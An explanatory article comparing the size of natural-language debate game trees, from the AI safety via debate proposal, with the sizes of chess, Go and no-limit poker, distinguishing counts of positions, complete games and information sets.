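# The size of natural-language debate game trees compared with chess, Go and poker

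## What is being counted when a game is called large?

AI safety via debate, proposed at OpenAI by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems argue in text about the answer to a question, a judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes it as one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

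The method relies on the hope that honesty wins when both debaters argue as well as the game allows. A debate of limited length is a finite zero-sum game, because it can go only finitely many ways and whatever one debater gains the other loses. Computers can solve two-player games of this kind in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the branching diagram of every way the game can go. This means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the tree's size. The tree for a debate in ordinary language has a branch for every text that either side could write, so it is fair to ask whether an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of such a tree can tell us anything about the debate.

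Chess, Go and no-limit poker are the obvious games to compare against, because researchers have published sizes for all three. But "size" can mean the number of finished games, of arrangements of pieces on a board, or of situations that a player can tell apart. These numbers can differ greatly for the same game.

### The debate game

In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following a plain-language instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

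"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. Neither side lists every consideration, such as the beaches, the month, or the case for Hawaii. If Alice switched to Hawaii at her second turn, she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

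Irving and colleagues describe debate as a tree in which every possible answer opens a branch and every possible reply opens another. The full reason why an answer is right may lie in the "exponentially large tree" of all possible debates, which no person could read. A single debate is one path through this tree, and they argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole. They compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on the entire tree, yet one game between strong players gives some evidence about which moves were good. The inference requires lying to be harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Debate is needed only when the tree is too large for the judge to read, but the inference also requires strong players, and it is an open question how anyone finds good play in a very large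 tree.

Researchers now run debates with different speaking orders. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind on alternating turns. One player solves a mathematics problem, the other criticises the solution in at most 150 words, and in a longer variant the first player answers the criticism. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write at the same time, for three turns each of up to 100 words, because earlier work had found that a judge can favour whoever speaks second. Irving and colleagues had already suggested simultaneous statements to correct that asymmetry. The choice between alternating and simultaneous turns changes some of the counts but not others.

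### A toy debate, counted in full

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked whether a bridge is safe. The vocabulary has two words, "yes" and "no", and every utterance (one debater's text in one turn) is a single word. Each debater speaks once in each of two rounds, making four utterances. The first round can stand for their answers and the second for one statement each.

A history is the full sequence of moves so far, starting from the empty history before anyone has spoken. An appendix to *Game Theory*, an open textbook (Bonanno, 2015), defines a whole game through its histories. The tree follows from this definition, with a node for each history and a line from it to every history that is one move longer. The toy debate has one empty history, two histories after Alice's first word, four after Bob's reply, eight after Alice's second word and sixteen at the end. The last sixteen are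 leaves, or finished debates. The other fifteen (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) are decision nodes, where somebody still has to speak. The branching factor, the number of moves available at a node, is two at every decision node.

In this tree, the judge's verdict is a number attached to each leaf, not a move. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) defines the game this way, with a finite set of strategies for each debater and a verifier that turns all the messages into a payoff between −1 and 1. A judge whose verdicts vary also fits this model. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge model eight times and set each side's payoff to its share of the votes, so if Alice wins six of the eight, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. These payoffs sum to one rather than zero, but the equilibria are the same.

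Counting positions can give a smaller number than counting histories. A position includes only what matters for the rest of the game, so two histories can lead to the same position, which chess players call a transposition. Suppose the judge of the toy debate only tallies how many times anyone said "yes". Then "yes, no" and "no, yes" are interchangeable after the first round, and the fifteen decision nodes shrink to ten positions. If the judge cares about who said what and in which order, every history is a separate position.

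Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, gave the two counts the names that writers on board games still use. State-space complexity is the number of legal positions that play can reach from the start. Game-tree complexity is the number of leaves in a search that looks at every move, down to the smallest depth that settles the result. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, while Allis's estimate of its game-tree complexity is 9!, or 362,880. Chess has roughly 10^50 positions and a game-tree complexity of roughly 10^123. Game-tree complexity also depends on how deep the search must go. If the toy judge ignored the second round, a search two utterances deep would settle the result, and the game-tree complexity would be four instead of sixteen.

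Both counts treat every node as distinct, even where a player may be unable to tell some of them apart. An information set is a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart, so the player must act the same way at all of them. When the toy debaters alternate turns, each has heard every earlier word, so each of the fifteen decision nodes is its own information set. The debate is then a game of perfect information, like chess.

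If Alice and Bob instead speak at the same time, the tree can still show Alice's word first, provided Bob does not know which branch he is on. His two nodes in the first round become one information set. His eight nodes in the second round become four information sets, because he knows both words from the first round but not the word Alice is saying now. Alice still has one information set in the first round and four in the second. The total number of information sets falls from fifteen to ten, but the number of leaves stays the same.

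*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) also counts infoset-actions, each of which is one legal move at one information set. Storing a strategy means storing a probability for each infoset-action, so their number determines how much memory the strategy takes up. Counterfactual regret minimization, a standard algorithm for approximating good play in poker, usually keeps two eight-byte numbers per infoset-action. The toy debate has thirty infoset-actions with alternating turns and twenty with simultaneous turns, so the algorithm would need 480 bytes for the alternating version and 320 for the simultaneous one.

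Even careful authors mix these measures. Johanson defines poker's game states as possible sequences of actions, which are histories, but compares them with a figure of 10^47 for chess that leaves out transpositions and therefore counts positions.

### Strategies and equilibrium

A pure strategy is a plan that specifies one move for each of a player's information sets. With alternating turns, Alice has five information sets, one at her first word and four at her second. She has two choices at each, so she has 2^5 = 32 pure strategies. Bob has ten information sets, two at his first word and eight at his second, so he has 2^10 = 1,024. With simultaneous turns, each player has five information sets and 32 pure strategies.

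| Count for the toy debate | Alternating turns | Simultaneous turns |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 16 | 16 |
| Decision nodes | 15 | 15 |
| Information sets | 15 | 10 |
| Infoset-actions | 30 | 20 |
| Alice's pure strategies | 32 | 32 |
| Bob's pure strategies | 1,024 | 32 |

The number of strategies grows much faster than the number of nodes. For an alternating game with sixteen possible endings, a table that pairs every plan of Alice's with every plan of Bob's would have 32,768 cells. Von Stengel's lecture slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, give the example of a simplified poker game with 13 information sets and 8,192 pure strategies. Some of the detail in these plans is redundant, since a plan in which Alice opens with "yes" also has to specify what she would say later if she had opened with "no". Reduced strategies, which Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use throughout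 *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, leave such entries blank. Alice then has 8 plans and Bob has 64, but the number of plans can still grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The polynomial-time guarantee exists because a zero-sum game can be solved without the table of plans. Von Stengel describes a linear program for this whose size is proportional to that of the tree.

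The guarantee requires perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what they have learned or done. If Alice forgot her first word before choosing her second, she would lack perfect recall, and her four information sets in the second round would merge into two. A debater who can see the transcript avoids this problem. Without perfect recall, as Carminati and colleagues note, finding an equilibrium in mixed strategies is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

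An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating. Suppose the toy judge rules for Alice when the two words of the second round match, and for Bob otherwise. If the turns alternate, Bob hears Alice's word, says the other one and wins every time. If they speak at once, either player can exploit an opponent who always says the same word, so the only safe strategy is to choose by coin toss, and each then wins half the time. Allis states the general rule that a pure strategy is always good enough in a game of perfect information, while hidden information may force a player to randomise.

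This is partly why Irving and colleagues, who wanted to allow for simultaneous turns, speak of Nash equilibria and not simply of optimal play. They point out that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, each debater writes private reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. If that text counted as moves, it would add branches to the tree, and the opponent would be unable to tell some nodes apart. Since the verdict depends only on the visible text, it is simpler to count only that text.

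### Tokens and powers of ten

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than choosing between "yes" and "no". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes how a tokenizer cuts raw text into tokens before a model processes any of it. The vocabulary is the list of all tokens the tokenizer can produce. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the tokenizer introduced with ChatGPT and GPT-4 had about 100,000, and GPT-4o had roughly 200,000.

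Three numbers describe a text debate: V, the number of tokens in the vocabulary; L, the number of tokens in an utterance; and n, the total number of utterances. The toy debate has V = 2, L = 1 and n = 4. A more realistic case, in round numbers for easy arithmetic, has V = 100,000, L = 100 and n = 10, which is five rounds between two debaters and 1,000 tokens in all. The debates of Carro and colleagues are roughly this size, with six turns of up to 100 words.

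A larger vocabulary V usually cuts the same text into fewer tokens, which lowers L. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the two effects do not generally cancel. They were studying a measure of model quality, but for a model that has learned nothing and treats all tokens as equally likely, that measure is the number of tokens per byte of text times log V. This is also the logarithm, per byte, of V^L, the number of possible strings of L tokens. The count for a debate therefore depends somewhat on the tokenizer as well as on the amount of text.

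With V = 100,000, or 10^5, a debater has 10^5 choices for a one-token utterance, 10^10 for two tokens and 10^15 for three. Each further token multiplies the choices by a hundred thousand but adds only five to the exponent, which is why people compare games by their exponents. An error by a factor of a million changes the exponent by six, which hardly matters when the exponent is in the hundreds. But if two games' exponents differ by six, one game is still a million times as large as the other. Allis had to compress the scale further to fit the classic board games on one chart, whose axes show the exponent with marks at 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

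When the number of steps in a computation is polynomial in the size of the tree, it is also easy to express as a power of ten. If the number of steps grows as the square of the tree's size, the exponent doubles, so a tree of 10^6 nodes takes about 10^12 steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Allis put the limit for enumerating every position of a game with 1994 technology at about 10^11 positions. Computers have improved enormously since then, but every additional token in a debate multiplies the number of possible texts by 10^5.

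## How large are chess and Go, and what do the famous numbers measure?

The best-known figure for the size of a game is 10^120, the Shannon number for chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) used it to explain why a machine could not play perfectly by working through every continuation. Data from master games suggested that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, and that this number stays fairly constant until the game is nearly over. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs before one player resigns, so there are about (10^3)^40 = 10^120 ways to play one.

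Shannon's estimate of 10^120 variations in chess is rough. He rounded 900 up to 1,000 before raising it to the 40th power. Without the rounding, the result is about 1.5 × 10^118, nearly seventy times smaller. He also wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That is true but far too low, since dividing 10^120 variations by that speed gives about 3 × 10^106 years.

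Allis's figure of 10^123 comes from the same method, with 35 legal moves instead of 30 and a game of 80 single moves. The five extra choices per move make the tree more than 200,000 times larger over 80 moves.

Shannon's 10^120 and Allis's 10^123 both estimate the number of chess games of ordinary length, including all the senseless ones. Shannon's typical game ends in resignation, although he pointed out that a machine would have to calculate all the way to checkmate. Allis needed the smallest depth that settles the result, but nobody knows it for chess, so he used the average length of tournament games. The rules allow much longer games, up to 8,848.5 moves according to *The longest possible chess game*, which is over two hundred times the length of Shannon's typical game.

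### Chess positions

Shannon also considered a second way to play perfectly, using a dictionary that lists the correct move for every position. Its size depends on the number of positions, which he estimated as 64!/(32!(8!)^2(2!)^6), or roughly 10^43. The formula counts the ways to place all 32 chessmen on 64 squares. It divides by 8! twice because the eight pawns of each colour are interchangeable, and by 2! six times for each colour's pairs of rooks, knights and bishops.

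The estimate leaves out positions that arise after a capture or a pawn promotion, as Gourion (2021) explains in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams*. It also includes many arrangements, especially of pawns, that no game can produce.

Allis thought Shannon's figure of 10^43 chess positions was too low. He calculated an upper bound of 5 × 10^52, then assumed a figure of 10^50. That was too high, because Chinchalkar proved in 1996 that there are at most about 1.78 × 10^46 legal positions. The current estimate is 4.82 × 10^44, which supports Allis's view that Shannon's figure was too low. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, dates this estimate to work he did in 2021 with the help of Peter Österlund and others.

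Tromp and his collaborators estimated the number of legal chess positions by sampling. If each square could hold any of the twelve kinds of piece or nothing, there would be 13^64, or about 2 × 10^71, arrangements. So few of these are legal that a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none. The team instead built a much smaller set, of about 8.73 × 10^45 positions, that is sure to contain every legal one. The size of this set is also the best upper bound mentioned here. Tromp wrote a program that turns any number up to that size into a position, so the team could draw two million positions at random. For each one, they found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no such game exists. Slightly more than one in twenty were legal, and the resulting estimate has a 95% margin of error of only 0.03 × 10^44.

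Some texts still use older figures. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, gives 10^47 for chess, more than ten times the upper bound.

Even the number of legal chess positions is a poor measure of the positions that players meet. Gourion showed that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements can arise if no pawn promotes. Nearly all legal positions therefore require at least one promotion, but many real games end without any.

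### Counting Go positions without listing them

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are 3^361, or about 1.74 × 10^172, possible arrangements. Most of them are illegal. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group without liberties comes off the board, so a position is legal exactly when every group has at least one liberty.

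*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) illustrates this on a 2 × 2 board, which has 3^4 = 81 possible arrangements. Sixteen are illegal because they have no empty point, so no group has a liberty. Eight more are illegal because a single stone sits between two stones of the other colour and has no empty neighbour. This leaves 57 legal positions.

Chess, unlike Go, has no simple test for whether a position is legal, because a chess position is legal only if some game leads to it. In *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (Shotwell, 2016), Tromp says that deciding this can be arbitrarily hard even for one position. This is why we have only an estimate of the number of legal chess positions but an exact count for Go.

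The 10^172 fillings are too many to test one by one, so the method of Tromp and Farnebäck sweeps across the board, filling one point at a time, and keeps only the information that can still affect legality. The method is easiest to follow on a board with a single row, filled from left to right. After each step, the row so far ends with an empty point, a stone whose group has a liberty, or a stone whose group still needs one.

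The next point can always be empty. After an empty point, a stone of either colour has a liberty immediately. After a stone with a liberty, another stone of the same colour shares that liberty, while a stone of the opposite colour starts a group that still needs one. If the last stone still needs a liberty, the next stone must have the same colour, because the opposite colour would leave the group without one. These rules give each line of the table from the line above. For example, an empty point can follow any three-point row, so 7 + 8 + 4 = 19 four-point rows end with an empty point.

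| Points in the row | Ends with an empty point | Ends with a stone that has a liberty | Ends with a stone that needs one | Legal positions | Possible games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 907 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 | 2,098,407,841 |

The legal positions are the rows that end in either of the first two ways. The calculation needs only three running totals, however long the row gets.

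On a full board, the program has to record the colours along the border between the filled and unfilled parts, which border stones still need a liberty, and which of those belong to the same group. If two partly filled boards match on all of this, exactly the same completions are legal for both, so the program adds their counts together. A board 19 points wide has at most about 363 billion border states, counting states that differ only by swapping black and white as one, which is far fewer than the roughly 10^170 legal positions.

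The computation the method needs grows exponentially with the width of the board, which is only the square root of the number of points. Tromp (2016), in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, says this slower growth made the 19 × 19 count possible. The computation ran from March to December 2015 and took over 250,000 hours of processor time. The result was about 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions, or 1.2% of all arrangements of black, white and empty points.

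### From positions to games

The last column of the table shows how quickly the number of possible games outgrows the number of positions. A row of four points has 41 legal positions but over two billion possible games. The 2 × 2 board has 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games.

These counts assume positional superko, a rule that forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Ignoring passes, a game is a path from the empty board that never visits the same position twice. Each position can lie on a huge number of these paths.

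For the 19 × 19 board, Tromp and Farnebäck proved that the number of games lies between 10^(10^48) and 10^(10^171). The upper bound follows from the ban on repetition, which means a game can visit each of the 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions at most once. A position has on average fewer than 361 different successors, so there are at most 361^(2.08 × 10^170) games. Tromp and Farnebäck proved the lower bound by constructing a family of extremely long games and counting the choices along the way. Walraet's *A Googolplex of Go Games* (2016) uses a much larger family to raise the lower bound to about 10^(10^104.77).

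Nobody would play these games, in which one player may fill much of the board while the other passes, and the stones are then removed to make room for more. Allis's figure for Go is based on something closer to normal play. It assumes an average of 250 legal moves per position and a length of 150 moves, which gives a tree with 250^150, or about 10^360, leaves. This figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. Walraet mentions a common estimate of 10^800 for "normal" games, which assumes 100 legal moves per position and a length of 400 moves.

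Popular comparisons often give 10^120 for chess and 10^170 for Go. The first is the number of chess games of typical length and the second is the number of Go positions, so comparing them doesn't show how much larger Go is.

| What the number counts | Chess | Go, 19 × 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 4.8 × 10^44 (estimate) | 2.08 × 10^170 (exact) |
| Games of typical length | 10^120 (Shannon) or 10^123 (Allis) | 10^360 (Allis) |
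| All games under the rules | finite, with games of up to 8,848.5 moves | between 10^(10^104.77) and 10^(10^171) |

Comparing the number of chess games with the number of Go positions makes Go look about 10^50 times as large as chess. Comparing positions with positions gives a factor of more than 10^125, and comparing Allis's estimates of the two game trees gives about 10^237. A debate transcript is a history, as a game is, so the number of possible transcripts should be compared with the number of possible games.

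### Why solvers work with positions

A program that solves a game can avoid searching most of the tree, because what each side can force from a position does not depend on how the players got there. The program saves each position's result in a transposition table. When it reaches the same position by a different sequence of moves, it looks up the result instead of searching again. In effect it searches what *Learning to Play* calls the game graph, in which each position appears only once. Symmetry can shrink the graph further. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, but only 765 if rotations and reflections count as the same.

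Even in Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high and try to get four in a line, the game tree has far more leaves than the game has positions. Allis assumed four choices per move and 36 moves, which gives 4^36, or about 5 × 10^21, leaves. The exact number of positions, which Tromp and Farnebäck take from Edelkamp and Kissmann, is 4,531,985,219,092, or about one for every billion leaves.

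Two programs solved Connect Four in 1988 and found that the first player can force a win. Solving it "strongly" is harder because it requires the result from every position, not just the start. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) uses a binary decision diagram, which lets the descriptions of many positions share their common parts instead of storing each position separately. The diagram for all 4.5 trillion positions has only 59,853,336 nodes, and the computer built it in two and a quarter hours.

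Othello is much larger, with about 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games. In 1994, Allis thought it extremely unlikely that the game would be solved soon. There were far too many positions to enumerate, and the tree was too large to search to the end. *Othello is Solved* (2023) nevertheless reports that the game is a draw with best play. This is a weak solution, which gives the result from the starting position and a strategy for each player that secures it.

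A weak solution does not need a value for every position, because proving that a player can secure a draw takes only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves. The search can ignore the positions that follow the other replies. Allis notes that alpha-beta search, the standard method for skipping such branches, can examine only roughly the square root of the number of leaves if it tries the best moves first. For Othello that would still be about 10^29 positions. The actual solution required far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted.

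A solver can merge two histories only if they allow the same continuations with the same results. For this reason, Shannon's definition of a chess position includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. He ignored the draw by repetition for simplicity.

Two games of Go can reach the same board by different routes, and under superko a move that is legal in one may be illegal in the other because it would recreate an earlier position. A solver that stores only the stones on the board can therefore get the wrong answer. The same problem arises in a debate if the judge's verdict depends on the whole transcript.

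## Where does poker's figure of 10^161 decision points come from?

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards from each other, so researchers usually measure the size of poker in information sets, or decision points. The usual figure for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, 10^161, comes from Johanson, who counted the information sets exactly and printed all 162 digits.

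The figure of 10^161 decision points applies to a version of poker in which each player has $20,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars. Another version, with stacks just as large relative to the blinds but coarser bet sizes, has only about 10^48 decision points. The

 figure therefore depends much more on how finely players can vary their bets than on the cards.

### Heads-up hold'em

In heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Five public cards then appear in three stages: three on the "flop", one on the "turn" and one on the "river". The players bet before the flop and after each stage, making four rounds of betting. To start the pot, one player must put in a small blind and the other a big blind twice as large.

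A player facing a bet can fold and lose the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. A player with no bet to match can check, passing the turn without adding money. If nobody folds, the pot goes to whoever makes the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five public ones. In research competitions, both players start every hand with the same amount of money, called a stack, so each hand is a separate game.

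Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet and allows at most four bets per round. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any amount from a minimum up to their whole stack.

### Limit hold'em, round by round

The bets a player may make do not depend on the cards, so Johanson counted the deals and the betting sequences separately and multiplied the two counts. Before the flop, a player can hold any of 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 pairs of cards. The big blind counts as the first of the four bets, which leaves room for three raises. A player may have to act at the start, after a call, after one, two or three raises, or after a call followed by one, two or three raises. These eight decision points give 1,326 × 8 = 10,608 information sets.

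The betting can reach the flop in seven ways. A player who sees only their own two cards has 50 unseen cards, so there are 19,600 possible flops for each two-card hand. On the flop, the blinds no longer use up a bet, so there are ten points at which someone has to act and nine ways to reach the next round. The turn and the river work the same way, with 47 possible cards for the turn and 46 for the river.

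| Round | Deals as one player sees them | Betting sequences that lead to a decision | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,326 | 8 | 10,608 |
| Flop | 25,989,600 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 1.819 × 10^9 |
| Turn | 1,221,511,200 | 7 × 9 × 10 = 630 | 7.696 × 10^11 |
| River | 56,189,515,200 | 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 = 5,670 | 3.186 × 10^14 |

The total for both players' decisions is 319,365,922,522,608, or about 3.194 × 10^14, and more than 99.7% of it comes from the river. Johanson left out one legal but pointless move, folding when there is no bet to match.

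Many of these information sets are equivalent. The four suits rank equally in hold'em, so before the flop an ace and king of hearts are worth as much as an ace and king of spades. If hands that differ only in the names of the suits count as one, the 1,326 starting hands shrink to 169: 13 pairs, 78 hands with two different ranks in the same suit, and 78 with two different ranks in different suits.

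This merging reduces the whole game to 1.380 × 10^13 information sets, about 23 times fewer than before. There are 24 ways to rename four suits, so most river deals have 24 equivalent versions. Some have fewer, because swapping two suits that are not among the cards changes nothing. The smaller game loses no strategic detail, since a player can use the same plan for every version of a deal.

Both counts appear in the literature. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) gives the count before merging, over 10^14 information sets, for the game it describes as essentially solved.

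### Why there are 990 game states for each information set

An observer who sees both players' cards can distinguish more situations than either player can. Johanson calls the situations this observer can distinguish game states, and limit hold'em has 3.162 × 10^17 of them, about 990 for each information set. On the river, a player sees their own two cards and the five on the table. The opponent may hold any two of the other 45, which gives 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 possible hands.

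The opponent has more possible hands in earlier rounds, starting at 1,225 before the flop, but those rounds add so little to the totals that the overall ratio stays very close to 990. The same reasoning works for a small no-limit game that Johanson designed for testing algorithms. It uses a 20-card deck and ends with the betting on the flop, when a player can see five cards. That leaves 15 cards, so the opponent may hold any of 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. Johanson's totals for that game, 3.26 × 10^11 states and 3.10 × 10^9 information sets, also differ by a factor of 105.

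Hidden cards therefore change the count by only about three powers of ten.

### Counting no-limit betting without listing it

Johanson's method for limit hold'em does not work for no-limit, because a large bet in one round leaves less money for the next. Listing the betting sequences one by one is also impossible, because the $20,000 game has about 2 × 10^95 sequences that lead to a decision before the flop alone.

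The solution is to group betting sequences that leave the same options. Suppose the blinds are $50 and $100, the first player raises to $600, and the second calls. Each player has $19,400 left at the flop. The same is true if the first player raises to $300, the second raises to $600, and the first calls. The same bets are possible from then on, so the program needs to work out the continuations only once.

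Within a round, the legal bets depend only on how much money the player to act has left, how large a bet they face, and whether they may check because they are first to act. Johanson calls each combination a configuration and uses dynamic programming, a method that builds a large count from smaller ones, to find how many betting sequences lead to each.

The program begins with the hand's only starting configuration, where the first player has $19,950 left after the small blind and needs $50 to match the big blind. It then goes through every legal move. If a million sequences lead to one configuration and a certain raise leads from there to another, the program adds a million to the second configuration's total number of sequences. Because money never returns to a player's stack and bets never get smaller during a round, the program can take the configurations in an order that completes each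 total before using it.

Finally, the program adds up the betting sequences that lead to a decision in each round and multiplies each total by the number of card deals, as in the limit game. For stacks of $20,000, it needs about 20,000 × 20,000 = 400 million running totals, which it can reuse from round to round. The calculation took nearly two days. Tromp and Farnebäck's count of Go positions uses a similar method.

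A poker player cannot merge betting histories so freely. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) explains that the right decision depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, and that the opponent's earlier actions are evidence of those cards. Someone who raises to $600 immediately may tend to have different cards from someone who raises to $300 and then calls another raise. The two histories allow the same bets afterwards, but they remain separate information sets.

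### The 2010 competition game

The Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted the $20,000 game, with blinds of $50 and $100, in 2010. According to Johanson, the game has 6.31 × 10^164 game states and 6.38 × 10^161 information sets, again a ratio of 990. Merging equivalent suits leaves 2.76 × 10^160 information sets. The game tree has about 1.26 × 10^165 leaves, each of which is a finished hand.

Almost all of this size comes from the betting. About 1.13 × 10^151 betting sequences lead to a decision on the river, while the cards contribute a factor of only 5.6 × 10^10.

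An average branching factor can also be misleading. The first player has 19,803 legal moves: fold, call, or raise to any whole number of dollars from $200 to $20,000. Yet Johanson's count of 1.91 × 10^162 infoset-actions averages only three per information set. A player who faces a bet on the river can end the hand by folding or calling, and any raise leads to a new decision. Each new decision follows from exactly one earlier move, so there is on average only about one raise per decision, however many bet sizes the rules allow.

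### The same stacks with finer bets

Before 2010, the competition used two smaller no-limit games, both with blinds of $1 and $2. Stacks were $1,000 in 2007 and 2008 and $400 in 2009. In 2010, the competitors decided to raise the stakes while keeping stacks at 200 big blinds. A bet could still be any whole number of dollars, but a dollar was now a hundredth of a big blind instead of half.

| Game | Stack in big blinds | Game states | Information sets | After merging suits |
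|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | not relevant | 3.16 × 10^17 | 3.19 × 10^14 | 1.38 × 10^13 |
| $1-$2, $400 stacks | 200 | 1.38 × 10^51 | 1.39 × 10^48 | 6.00 × 10^46 |
| $1-$2, $1,000 stacks | 500 | 7.16 × 10^75 | 7.23 × 10^72 | 3.13 × 10^71 |
| $50-$100, $20,000 stacks | 200 | 6.31 × 10^164 | 6.38 × 10^161 | 2.76 × 10^160 |

The $400 game and the $20,000 game have the same cards, the same four rounds and equally deep stacks. The second is more than 10^113 times as large only because it allows finer bet sizes. Deepening the stacks from 200 to 500 big blinds, without changing the bet sizes, multiplies the number of information sets by only about 5 × 10^24.

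The difference can be this large because the extra choices multiply with every raise. In both games, a raise must be at least one big blind and at least as large as the previous raise in that round. Suppose two raises together add four big blinds to the bet. In the $1-$2 game, there are three possibilities: $2 and $6, $3 and $5, or $4 and $4. In the $50-$100 game, the first raise can be any whole number of dollars from $100 to $200, which gives 101 possibilities. If three raises together add six big blinds, there are 7 possibilities in the $1-$2 game and 7,651 in the $50-$100 game. The rules allow up to 199 raises before the flop.

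Few of these differences matter to a player. Johanson writes that with a $20,000 stack, there is probably little benefit in distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet, compared with treating both as $100. Brown and Sandholm make the same point in *Libratus* about bets of $500 and $501, and add that programs usually group such bets and use one strategy for both.

A game with a fixed set of bet sizes is far smaller. *NashPG* (2025), a paper on training programs to play games with hidden information, describes a version with stacks of 100 big blinds. Players can choose from 14 bet sizes between 20% and 400% of the pot, or bet everything, with at most 16 bets and raises per round. This restricted game has 1.338 × 10^20 information sets, which the paper uses as a lower bound for the full game. The number of possible deals is the same as in Johanson's count, but only about 2.4 × 10^9 betting sequences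 lead to a decision on the river. Some of the reduction comes from the shorter stacks rather than the fixed bet sizes.

### How the figure travels

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) describes the $50-$100 game as still the standard version for research, but papers give different exponents for its number of decision points. Brown and Sandholm give 10^161. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2018) cites Johanson for 10^162, the nearest power of ten to 6.38 × 10^161. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives 10^160, which matches the count after merging suits.

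Brown and Sandholm compare their figure of 10^161 for no-limit hold'em with 10^13 for limit hold'em. Markowitz and colleagues make the same comparison with their figure of 10^162. Only the limit figure merges equivalent suits, but this inconsistency accounts for just a factor of 23 in a gap of almost 150 powers of ten.

*Learning to Play* gives a more confusing range of 10^18 to 10^161 for the "state space" of no-limit hold'em. The upper figure counts information sets, and the lower one is close to the number of game states in limit hold'em. Johanson's counts are exact once the stacks and bet sizes are fixed, so the range doesn't reflect uncertainty about the size of the game.

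Moravčík and colleagues call no-limit hold'em "comparable in size to go", with more than 10^160 decision points compared with approximately 10^170 for Go. The Go figure is a count of positions, while the poker figure counts every betting history separately. Markowitz and colleagues also list both games in one table, but they state that it gives distinct states for games like Go and information sets for games like poker.

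Poker looks much smaller than Go when both are measured by number of positions. A poker position would consist of all the cards dealt, the money left, the bet to match, whose turn it is and whether that player may check. Doubling Johanson's 400 million combinations of stack and bet to account for whose turn it is, and doubling again for the right to check, gives 1.6 billion arrangements per round. There are 5.56 × 10^13 ways to deal both players' cards and the full board, so poker has fewer than 10^23 positions in total. Go is also larger when both are measured by number of complete games.

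| What the number counts | Poker, $50-$100 with $20,000 stacks | Go, 19 × 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | fewer than 10^23 | 2.08 × 10^170 |
| Complete games | 1.26 × 10^165 | 10^360 at typical length, and at least 10^(10^104.77) under the rules |
| Situations that a full strategy must cover | 6.38 × 10^161 information sets | about 10^170 positions, ignoring superko |

The comparison by Moravčík and colleagues makes sense as a measure of how long a complete strategy would be, because a Go player can usually choose a move from the position alone, while a poker player needs the betting history as evidence about the opponent's cards. The comparison does not show that the two game trees are similar in size. Debate transcripts should be compared with the number of finished poker hands, which is 1.26 × 10^165.

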